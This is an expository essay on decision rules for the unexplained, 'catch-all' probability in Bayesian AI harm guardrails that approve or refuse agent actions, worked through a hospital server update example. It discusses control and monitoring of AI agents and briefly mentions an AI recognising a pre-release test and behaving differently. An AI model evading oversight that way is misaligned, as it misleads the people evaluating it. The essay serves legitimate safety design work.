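# Decision rules for unexplained probability in an AI harm guardrail

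## What the guardrail decides and what probability is left over

A harm guardrail is an AI system that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, then approves the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. The action usually comes from another AI, an agent that writes code, sends messages or runs commands on somebody's computer. Guardrails in this broad sense are already in everyday use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier evaluates each action and blocks the ones that look harmful, so the user no longer has to approve every command. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a separate reviewing agent for much the same job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to both frequent human approval and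 unrestricted access.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for checking each action because the tests developers run before releasing an AI are only spot checks. A test can reveal bad behaviour, but an AI that passes might still behave badly under other conditions, or might have recognised the test.

In the designs that Bengio and his collaborators have developed, the guardrail calculates the probability of harm from a list of explanations of how the world works. The list is incomplete, so some probability belongs to explanations that are not on it. The system can't use those missing explanations to predict harm. A designer therefore has to assume something about the leftover probability, and that assumption can turn an approval into a refusal.

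### Theories and their weights

The guardrail treats harm as a yes-or-no event, with H = 1 if the action leads to harm and H = 0 if it does not. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) leaves open what counts as harm and requires only that it be binary. A theory is an explicit explanation of the data so far that also gives a probability of harm for each proposed action.

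Usually several theories fit the same data, and a Bayesian guardrail keeps all of them, each with a weight. A theory's prior is its weight before any data come in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases the prior on simplicity. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. A theory's likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The guardrail multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. This gives each theory's posterior, its weight after the data are taken into account.

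Suppose two theories have priors of 0.75 and 0.25, and the data had probability 0.2 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.15 and 0.10, and dividing each product by their sum gives posterior weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The second theory's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.4 because the data were more probable under it.

The guardrail's estimate of harm is the average of the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest case, in which two theories agree equally well with all past observations and the system averages across both instead of choosing one. A learner that chose one could become very sure that an action is safe while an equally good explanation predicts disaster.

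Bengio and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 paper with a committee of wise people who hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging amounts to a vote with equal weights. The vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority, and one remedy is to use the highest probability of harm that any member gives. Both methods assume that the correct member is on the committee. The paper's mathematical bounds on harm rely on the same assumption, since they hold only if the true theory has a prior above zero.

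### Where the refusal threshold comes from

The guardrail also needs a refusal threshold, C, which is the highest harm probability at which it still approves an action. A designer can set C by weighing losses and gains instead of picking it by feel.

Suppose that a completed action brings a benefit worth g, that harm, if it follows, costs L in the same units, and that a refused action brings nothing and costs nothing. Write P for the total probability of harm. Approving is worth g − P × L on average, and refusing is worth 0. Approving is at least as good as refusing when g − P × L ≥ 0, which is to say when

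P ≤ g/L, so that C = g/L.

If the loss would be a hundred times as large as the benefit, the guardrail should approve up to a harm probability of 0.01.

This version assumes that the benefit arrives whether or not harm follows. If harm wipes out the benefit, approving is worth (1 − P) × g − P × L, and the threshold becomes g/(g + L). With L at a hundred times g, that is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the simpler formula is close enough when the harm is much larger than the benefit. A harder assumption to satisfy is that g and L can be measured on one scale. A rough comparison is feasible between a delayed software update and lost files, but it is much harder when deaths are involved. Choosing C directly does not avoid the difficulty, because any choice of C implies a ratio between g and L.

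*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces this cost structure to Angstrom in 1922 and reports that Thompson and Brier used it in 1955. Forecasters use it to decide, for example, whether rain is likely enough to justify taking cover. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer set the threshold at the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility, as *The threshold model revisited* explains. Forecasters write C for the cost of the precaution and C/L for the threshold, but here C is the threshold itself. The same scheme covers referral to a person. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to faulty AI answers, expressing the cost of human review as a share of the loss it prevents. Review is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds that share.

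A threshold also affects which mistakes matter. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines a model that executes an action when its hazard probability is at or below a fixed threshold. The paper notes that an error changes the decision if it moves the probability across the threshold, while a larger error that leaves it on the same side may change nothing. The same assumption about the leftover probability can therefore be badly wrong for one action without doing damage, yet only slightly wrong for the next and change the decision.

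### Why the list of theories is never complete

No machine can go through every possible theory. The guardrail designs instead use a neural network that generates theories, ideally producing each one as often as its posterior weight warrants. Such a network makes mistakes, and in February 2024 Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, sorted them into three kinds. (A "mode" here is a peak of the posterior, a theory or cluster of theories with high weight.)

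The mildest problem is inaccurate probabilities, where the network has the right theories but assigns them slightly wrong probabilities. More training can correct this, and the measured training error gives a margin of error for the estimate.

Spurious modes are wrong theories to which the network gives substantial weight. Bengio is not very worried by them, because they usually make the guardrail too cautious: it refuses a harmless action because a false theory predicts harm, but the network still considers the correct theory. The network's developers can also sample spurious theories and check them against data. This reassurance depends on the guardrail Bengio had in mind, which refuses an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts major harm. If the guardrail instead averages the theories' predictions, a spurious theory that predicts the action is safe takes weight away from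 the correct one and lowers the estimate of harm.

Missing modes are well-supported theories that the network fails to produce, and Bengio calls them the really serious danger. If the missing theory is the one that predicts harm, the guardrail will be confident and wrong. Ordinary sampling does not expose the gap, because the network gives the theory almost no probability and so almost never produces it, leaving no chance to measure and correct the error. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the search to that of a visually impaired person looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. Analogy with known mountains and luck both help, but only visiting every spot on the map would guarantee finding them all.

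More data may not help either. Posterior weights are relative, because they sum to one over the listed theories however poor the list is. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is absent, their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to show that the weight settles on the theories closest to the truth in how they predict the observations. A theory can predict those observations very well and still be wrong about a kind of harm they never included.

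Bengio proposes sampling more adventurously than the current network would and giving the system every theory that humans have written down. If the second remedy succeeded completely, the remaining gaps would be theories "that humans also miss". A reviewer can check whether the network has missed a mode by testing it on known theories. For example, if a database vendor has published a warning that a certain update deletes old backups, anyone can write that theory down, work out its prior and likelihood, and see that the network should have produced it. The reviewer has no such test for a fault that no engineer has ever described. More computing power might still lead the network to a theory of that fault, but the theory would have a lower prior. As Bengio observes, a human theory can be specified briefly by citing where it appears, whereas a wholly new one has to be spelled out, and longer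 descriptions get lower priors.

The guardrail is in the same position in both cases when it makes its decision, so a single reserve of probability has to cover both. The reserve does not cover spurious theories or inaccurate weights, which need their own corrections. Existing safety arguments for the design do not remove the need for the reserve. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves as a separate question whether even the exact posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

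### The formula for total harm

The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the represented theories is true. Its probability is the residual, r. Estimating r is a separate problem. "True" has to be read loosely, because hardly any theory is exactly right and a strict reading would push r close to 1. In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about catastrophic risks, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) call a theory *adequate* if it predicts the relevant features at the required precision. For a guardrail, the relevant feature is the probability of harm, and the prediction must be precise enough to determine correctly whether that probability is above or below C.

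Two more quantities complete the notation. The represented estimate, p, is the average harm probability over the represented theories, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. The residual harm rate, q, is the unknown probability that the action causes harm if the catch-all hypothesis is true. Either some represented theory is true, with probability 1 − r, or none is, with probability r. Adding up the two ways in which harm can come about gives

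total harm probability = (1 − r)p + rq.

Ord and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for risk reports. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance on condition that its argument is sound. Let the argument have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and let the catastrophe have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. (Their "flawed" is wider than the catch-all hypothesis, because it includes slips in calculation.)

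Ord and colleagues grant that extra uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but they argue that when the reported figure is extremely low, practically any value for the unknown part will be higher. The formula supports this, because the total differs from p by r(q − p). The residual therefore raises the estimate whenever q is above p, and when p is very small, q can be only slightly below it, if at all. For an action with a middling p, the correction could go either way.

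The same expression shows what happens when a designer ignores the residual. The guardrail then reports p as the total, which is correct only if r(q − p) = 0. When r is above zero, this requires q = p, so ignoring the residual assumes that unrepresented explanations make the action, on average, exactly as dangerous as the represented ones do. This is an odd assumption, because p changes from one action to the next and q would have to match it every time. Software that only rescales its theories' weights to sum to one has this assumption built in, even though nobody chose it.

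### An update on a hospital server

A small example will serve for comparing the alternatives. An agent asks to install an update on a hospital's scheduling server, and harm means the loss of patient records. The guardrail has two theories about the update. On the first, which has weight 0.6, the update replaces program files and leaves the database alone, and the probability of losing records is 0.001. On the second, with weight 0.4, it also rewrites some database tables, and the probability is 0.005. The represented estimate is

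p = 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.0026.

The hospital considers losing records a hundred times as bad as the update is good, so C = 0.01. If the guardrail ignores the residual, it approves the update by a wide margin. We can try two values for the residual, one below the threshold and one above it.

| Residual r | Contribution of the represented theories, (1 − r)p | Total harm probability |
|---|---|---|
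| 0.005 | 0.002587 | 0.002587 + 0.005q |
| 0.02 | 0.002548 | 0.002548 + 0.02q |

The only unknown in the last column is q, and neither theory gives its value. There are three rules for choosing it. The worst-case rule sets q to 1, as if harm were certain whenever the catch-all hypothesis is true. The base-rate rule sets q to a number b, taken from past frequencies or from judgement. The interval rule uses a set of values for q and bases the decision on the resulting range of harm probabilities. Under this rule, the guardrail's belief is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used together because no single one captures the belief.

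## Estimating how much probability to hold back

All three rules need a value for r, and the difficulty of finding one is much older than guardrails. The statistician George Barnard raised it in a discussion published in 1962, partly reproduced in the Error Statistics blog post *G.A. Barnard*. He pointed out that probabilities sum to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and he thought no such list ever is. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He conceded that the probability of "something else" might be poorly defined, but he thought it was usually very small.

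Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, wrote ε for that probability, the letter mathematicians use for a negligible amount. The hypotheses on the list would share the remaining 1 − ε as before. Barnard replied that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance". Lindley didn't dispute this and said he did not care what ε was as long as it was not one.

Lindley could ignore unlisted hypotheses because he only wanted to compare the listed ones with each other, and he could add a brilliant new one whenever somebody proposed it. A guardrail has to approve or refuse an action today, by comparing a total probability with C. Barnard also objected that two experiments may each give a probability of one third, yet need not justify the same action if the experimenters considered different sets of alternatives. This objection applies to a guardrail because it uses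 one threshold for thousands of actions, each with its own list of theories. A represented estimate of 0.0026 deserves more trust if it came from a thorough list than from a thin one, but there is no way to tell which from the figure alone.

### Why Bayes' rule cannot update the residual

Barnard also asked for the probability that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. Nobody knows this probability, which is a worse problem than choosing the size of ε. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace how philosophers have dealt with it. In 1970, Abner Shimony included a catch-all hypothesis to keep scientific reasoning open-minded, but advised against giving it a numerical prior. In 1992, John Earman described the catch-all as a well of probability to draw on when new theories are invented. Wenmackers and Romeijn also count work by Wesley Salmon from 1990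 among the forerunners of their own proposal.

The difficulty is easy to see in Bayes' rule. Write m for the probability of the data averaged over the represented theories, and x for the probability of the data if the catch-all hypothesis is true. Then

updated r = rx / (rx + (1 − r)m).

A designer can choose a starting r, and the guardrail can compute m. But x cannot be calculated, because the catch-all hypothesis is only the claim that the listed theories are false, and no prediction follows from that.

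Suppose the guardrail starts with r = 0.01 and then makes 20 observations, each of which had probability 0.5 under the represented theories. This makes m equal to 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If x may be anything from 0 to 1, the updated residual may be anything from 0 to about 0.9999. Some values in between are more instructive than the ends:

| Probability of each observation under the catch-all | Updated residual |
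|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.0012 |
| 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.55 | 0.064 |
| 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.9999 |

Even a modest predictive advantage over the listed theories can raise r substantially. If the unknown explanation assigned each observation a probability of 0.63 where the listed theories assigned 0.5, twenty observations would raise r from 0.01 to above 0.5.

The one constraint on x is that the catch-all's probabilities for all possible records must sum to one. If each observation is a yes or a no, there are about a million such records. The catch-all can give one record more than its even share only by giving others less, so r cannot rise for every possible record. This doesn't help the designer, who has one record and no way of knowing whether it is among those given more. Leaving r at 0.01 regardless of the data also requires an assumption about x, namely that x = m,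 so that the unknown explanations predicted the record exactly as well as the known ones did. Ignoring the residual made a similar hidden assumption about harm, that q = p.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show that a low probability is not enough to justify ignoring a theory, which was Savage's reason for ignoring "something else". In their example, an urn holds 10¹⁵ balls, and its contents depend on when a fair coin first lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, theory A is true, and every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. If it happens on the second, theory B is true, and every ball is marked B except one marked Z, and so on through the alphabet. Theory Z, with a prior of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, is that all the balls are marked Z.

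A reasoner who drops the last three theories gives up only about one ten-millionth of the prior probability. Then a Z comes out of the urn. The remaining theories all gave this result the same probability, 10⁻¹⁵, so their relative weights do not move and theory A stays at about 0.5. With theory Z back on the list, theory A drops to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. (The paper prints 3 × 10⁻⁷, but its own inputs give the smaller figure.)

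Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore very implausible or unknown theories only if one is certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory gave the evidence a reasonably large probability. A guardrail cannot meet the first condition. The second gets harder to meet as data accumulate, because the probability of a whole record shrinks with its length. Even a theory that gives every observation a probability of 0.99 gives a record of 1,000 observations a probability of only about 0.00004. In the formula above, a designer who doesn't know x can safely drop the catch-all only if r is far smaller than m, which is almost never true with a long record.

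### Reasoning without a number for the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that nobody can supply x and try to reason around the gap. They describe each hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to possible data. The catch-all is then the set of all the probability assignments that no listed hypothesis covers, with no weights on the members of the set. (The interval rule later uses credal sets of this kind to make decisions.)

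Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two versions of "open-minded Bayesianism". In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but both are symbols without values. Every posterior therefore contains unknowns, although these cancel in comparisons between two listed theories. The silent version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the list. They recommend using the silent version for ordinary updating and the vocal version when a new theory is introduced.

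The running example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so an inspector who began with equal priors is now practically certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are unlikely even for a careless kitchen, and the inspector thinks of a third theory, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

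To add the new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the old catch-all into the contaminated-strips theory and a smaller catch-all. They give the new theory a prior after the fact and rescale the old theories' priors, keeping the ratio between them. If all three theories have equal priors, contaminated strips are then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, which had seemed nearly certain only because the earlier calculation compared so few theories.

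Wenmackers and Romeijn give a good account of how to revise a list of theories, but their method doesn't give a guardrail its total harm probability. The silent version supplies p but omits r, while the vocal version includes r without giving it a value. They acknowledge that the method's conclusions are conditional on the true theory being on the list, and a guardrail has to act when it may not be.

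In the inspector's example, the five positive results were improbable on both theories, while other results would have been far more probable. For instance, even a careless kitchen had about a one-in-three chance of producing five clean dishes. A guardrail could look for this combination as a warning sign. A low probability alone is not evidence of a missing theory. In the 20-observation example, the data had a probability of one in a million, but so did every other possible record. When data are much less probable than the guardrail would expect from the listed theories, it could search for more theories or refer the action to a person. How far it should raise r is still unknown.

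Giving r a value revives an old worry of Earman's. Each new theory takes its prior from the same reserve, so later theories get less and less. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem by leaving the size of the reserve unspecified, and they admit that it returns if someone fixes the size. Suppose the hospital's guardrail holds back 0.02 and a newly found theory about the update takes 0.015 of it, leaving 0.005. The discovery also shows that the list of theories was worse than the designer thought, which is a reason to hold back more. Subtraction alone doesn't account for this, so a designer should reconsider r after each discovery.

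### Whether adding theories leads to the truth

A reasoner who keeps adding theories may eventually add the right one. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask whether the reasoner's probabilities for the next observation then approach the true ones. This is guaranteed for an ordinary Bayesian who starts with the true hypothesis, and also for an open-minded Bayesian, provided that there is a finite bound on how many new hypotheses will ever arrive.

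Without that bound, the guarantee can fail because of theories fitted to the data in hindsight. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, then after ten typical tosses, a new theory constructed to match exactly those results needs a prior of only 1 in 200 to end up with more than a tenth of the posterior. Its forecast for the eleventh toss can still be baseless. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct an endless sequence of such theories, each introduced after enough new data for its perfect fit to past results to outweigh its small prior. The reasoner's predictions never settle down, even though the true hypothesis is on the list and the new theories' priors all come from a limited reserve.

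Their remedy is to give a new theory no credit for data that came before it. They set its probability for the old data equal to the one the reasoner had already assigned, so the theory's posterior on arrival equals its prior. Combined with a limited reserve, this restores convergence for predictions of the next observation. The drawback is that the reasoner loses useful evidence. In the restaurant example with equal priors, the contaminated-strips theory would enter at one third, the careless-kitchen theory would keep nearly all the rest, and the inspector would have to run more tests to tell them apart. A guardrail would likewise give a vendor's new warning no credit for explaining why last month's backups had vanished.

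The simplicity prior that Bengio and colleagues use offers some protection with a smaller drawback. A theory with twenty unpredictable yes-or-no results written into it takes roughly twenty extra bits to describe. Each extra bit halves the theory's prior, which cancels the gain from fitting those results. A short theory that explains the old data well can keep the probability it gained by fitting them.

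None of this determines what r should be on a particular day, because the convergence results apply only after the true hypothesis joins the list, and the catch-all is meant for the time before that.

### Measuring the residual instead of updating it

A designer can avoid needing the missing likelihood, x, by estimating r directly after seeing the data, rather than choosing a prior for the catch-all and updating it. The estimate can be based on signs that the list is incomplete or on how often similar lists have been incomplete. However, this evidence usually comes from outside the case at hand.

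The most direct measurement uses a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed, which Good published in 1953. For a guardrail that samples theories, the estimate is the number of theories that have turned up exactly once divided by the number of draws. If the network has made 1,000 draws and four theories appeared only once, the estimate is 0.004. This approximates the probability that the next draw will be a theory the network hasn't produced yet, because exactly four of the 1,000 draws produced a theory that doesn't appear among the other 999.

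The estimate covers only what the network can produce, weighted by how often the network produces it. A missing mode hardly affects the estimate, because the network almost never generates it. More sampling can therefore make the estimate look better than it should. After 100,000 draws, there might be only 20 theories that appeared only once, giving an estimate of 0.0002, even though a theory the network cannot express is still missing. Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded theories are the same. If the network rewords a theory every time and each wording is counted separately, every draw looks like a new discovery.

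A reviewer can test how well the network searches for theories it has trouble reaching. One way is to keep a set of published fault reports out of its training data and count how many of the faults it finds on its own. Suppose it finds nine out of ten. If r was 0.02 and a fresh search for explanations of the hospital update finds nothing new, Bayes' rule lowers r to about 0.002, assuming the search never reports a false discovery. The rule works here because the new evidence is the failed search, and the test shows how often a search fails when there is something to find.

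But the network may be much worse at finding a fault that no engineer has described. If it would find such a fault only one time in ten, the same unsuccessful search lowers r from 0.02 to just 0.018. An unsuccessful search is therefore strong evidence only against the kinds of theory that the search is good at finding.

History leaves little doubt that such theories exist. Ord and colleagues give two examples. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat, was still unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying theory but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Better sampling might have revealed the lithium-7 omission, but it is hard to see how sampling theories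 built from the physics Kelvin knew could have revealed radioactive decay. These cases show that even careful work can have gaps, but Ord and colleagues chose them because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often gaps occur.

### How often expert arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often papers are seriously flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because an argument can easily be wrong without leading to a retraction. They therefore call the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in their own example "rather optimistic".

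They then break the reliability of an argument into parts:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

The theory is the general background, such as Newtonian mechanics, and the model applies it to a particular case, such as an asteroid. For a guardrail, only failures of theory and model belong in r. Calculation errors are not rare and need their own allowance. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply errors in about 1–2% of drug doses, and infer that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

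Small chances of error add up quickly in a long argument. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, included an argument of about 30 steps that the risk of a catastrophe from "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

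The argument had a gap. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap and repaired it. Their new bound on the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. This case shows that r and q are separate quantities, since an argument can be flawed without the activity being dangerous.

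For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. A disaster would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the chance of a flawed argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. A guardrail designer can use the same method to work out how precisely r must be known before any decision depends on it.

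They also explain that adding an independent argument, one that still holds if the first fails, makes the residual smaller. The collider's safety analysis included three such arguments about black holes. The first was that they would evaporate, the second that they could not lose their electric charge if they did not evaporate, and the third that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A second theory-generating network could reduce a guardrail's residual in the same way, but only to the extent that the two networks miss different theories. If both learned from the same documents, they probably miss many of the same ones.

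Biomedical retractions are only a loose proxy for gaps in a list of theories about a software update. Reviewers spend weeks on a paper, while a guardrail may have seconds, which suggests a higher rate of gaps. But installing an update is far more routine than most research findings, which suggests a lower rate. The range of 0.001 to 0.01 is better than none, but a designer should treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

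### Why people guess too low

Somebody has to judge whatever the designer cannot measure, and people tend to underestimate how much a list has left out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw shortened diagrams with only three named branches and were warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

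The "other" branch on the short lists absorbed only a fraction of the share that the first group gave to the missing branches. It would have absorbed all of that share if the people with short lists had allowed for what was missing. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years of experience.

| Who, and which branches were missing | Number of people | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match the full diagram |
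|---|---|---|---|
| Students, none | 93 | 0.078 | |
| Students, starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| Students, battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| Mechanics, starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 0.215 | 0.441 |

The two student groups moved about 16% and 28% of the missing share into "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The mechanics moved about 41%, compared with 16% for students with the same branches missing. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, although there were so few mechanics that the difference may not mean much. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. A designer therefore cannot count on expertise to remove the problem.

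In a second experiment by the original team, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place. This result is more worrying for guardrails, because a short list of ways an action could go wrong may lower a reviewer's estimate of the total risk as well as the share the reviewer sets aside for unknown causes.

The main reason seems to be that listed causes come to mind more easily than unlisted ones. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Kolzow, 1994) reports an experiment that separated this effect from other explanations and found that it broadly threatens estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity about which category a cause belongs to worsened the problem.

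The car experiment is a limited guide to r. It compared people's answers with those of others who saw the full diagram, and nobody checked either set against garage records. The missing branches were also ordinary causes that any driver has heard of, such as a flat battery, whereas r has to cover causes that no one has heard of. This second limit makes the result more troubling, because people who overlook familiar causes when they are not listed are unlikely to allow enough for unfamiliar ones. The experiment shows in which direction to correct a guess, but the size of the correction will depend on the people and the list. A designer can measure it by running the same test on the guardrail's own reviewers, with several known theories removed from the list.

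For the hospital update, suppose the count of one-off theories gives 0.004. Adding 0.001, the low end of the retraction range, for theories beyond the network's reach gives r = 0.005. But the retraction rate is lower than the rate of flaws, and people underestimate how much their lists leave out, so a cautious reviewer could reasonably replace the 0.001 with 0.016, which makes r = 0.02. The available evidence is not enough to determine which value of r is right, and the hospital's threshold of 0.01 lies between them.

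## Treating the leftover probability as certain harm

The worst-case rule sets q to 1, so the total harm probability becomes (1 − r)p + r. The guardrail approves an action when this total is at most C. Solving for p gives

p ≤ (C − r)/(1 − r).

With r at zero, this is the original threshold. As r grows, the guardrail demands a lower and lower p. The hospital's threshold of 0.01 gives these limits:

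| Residual r | Highest p the guardrail accepts | Hospital update, p = 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | approve |
| 0.001 | 0.0090 | approve |
| 0.005 | 0.0050 | approve |
| 0.008 | 0.0020 | refuse |
| 0.01 | 0 | refuse |
| 0.02 | none | refuse |

The verdict on the update changes at r = (0.01 − 0.0026)/(1 − 0.0026), or about 0.0074. The available evidence could support either r = 0.005, which is below this threshold, or r = 0.02, which is above it.

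Once r exceeds C, the guardrail refuses everything. Suppose the action is only to read the server's clock, and every represented theory gives it zero probability of losing records. The total is still r, so with r at 0.02 the guardrail refuses. Better evidence about the action can't help, because it can only lower p, which is already zero.

Since C = g/L, the guardrail refuses everything when L/g is greater than 1/r. With r = 0.005, it blocks any action whose possible harm is more than 200 times as bad as the action is good. With r = 0.02, the limit is 50 times. The rule is therefore least usable for the most serious harms. If a harm is so bad that C has to be one in a million, r must be below one in a million too, but the retraction figures for expert papers suggested a range of 0.001 to 0.01 for r. With r in that range, a worst-case guardrail against such a harm would block every action,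 which amounts to switching the agent off.

### One defined harm or the largest possible loss

The worst-case rule concerns one defined event, such as the loss of patient records, and that event still costs L. But people also use "worst case" for the largest loss anyone can conceive of. To see what that would do, write M for the loss if the catch-all hypothesis is true. Approving is then worthwhile only if

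g ≥ (1 − r)pL + rM.

For the hospital, let g = 1 and L = 100. With r = 0.005, the represented theories contribute an expected loss of about 0.26, so M can be at most about 148. Cutting r to one in a billion raises that limit to about 740 million. But if losses have no upper limit, a larger one is always conceivable, so any r above zero outweighs every benefit.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a related result about learning agents. At each step, their agent either abstains, which earns 0, or acts, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The possible loss grows with the distance between the current situation and familiar ones. If situations vary so widely that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss on that step.

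Liaw and Plaut make learning possible by assuming that rewards fall no faster than a fixed rate as situations become less familiar. This limits how much the agent can lose in nearly familiar situations, so it can learn safely there. The assumption seems better suited to a robot arm than to software, where changing one line of an update can completely change what it does.

Bengio and colleagues avoid unlimited losses in their 2024 paper by requiring harm to be a yes-or-no event. The worst-case rule needs either this requirement or an explicit cap on M. The drawback of a fixed event is that the guardrail covers only the harm somebody defined. If harm means losing patient records, neither p nor r includes the chance that the update publishes them online. The designer can widen the definition to include this, but L must then reflect the worst outcome the definition covers, which lowers C and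 produces more refusals.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the best formal support for this kind of caution. It describes an idealised agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps a large set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and earn after any sequence of actions. The agent updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight (for example, 95%). It then works out each plan's expected reward under whichever of these models is least favourable to that plan, and picks the plan with the highest result.

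An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To estimate how much reward the mentor would get, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

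Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, the set must contain a copy of the true world-model that is identical until E occurs and then pays zero reward forever. The copy and the truth make the same predictions until E occurs, so no amount of earlier data can lower the copy's weight relative to the truth's. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks something else or defers to the mentor. If w is the copy's prior weight, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

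1 − (1 − β)/w.

Suppose w is one in a million and the designer wants at most a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 10⁻⁸, so the agent has to plan for the worst case across 99.999999% of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led action first would help, because it raises the weights of the true model and its copy together. But the ratio between them stays fixed. Under a simplicity prior, if describing E takes 20 extra bits, the copy can never have more than about a millionth of the weight, so mentoring cannot raise the limit on 1 − β above about 10⁻⁸.

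A program only has to be able to recognise E within the time and memory limits that define the set of models. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. The mentor doesn't have to spot danger in the agent's plans either. Cohen and Hutter note that a person might not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet could still be trusted not to carry it out by accident.

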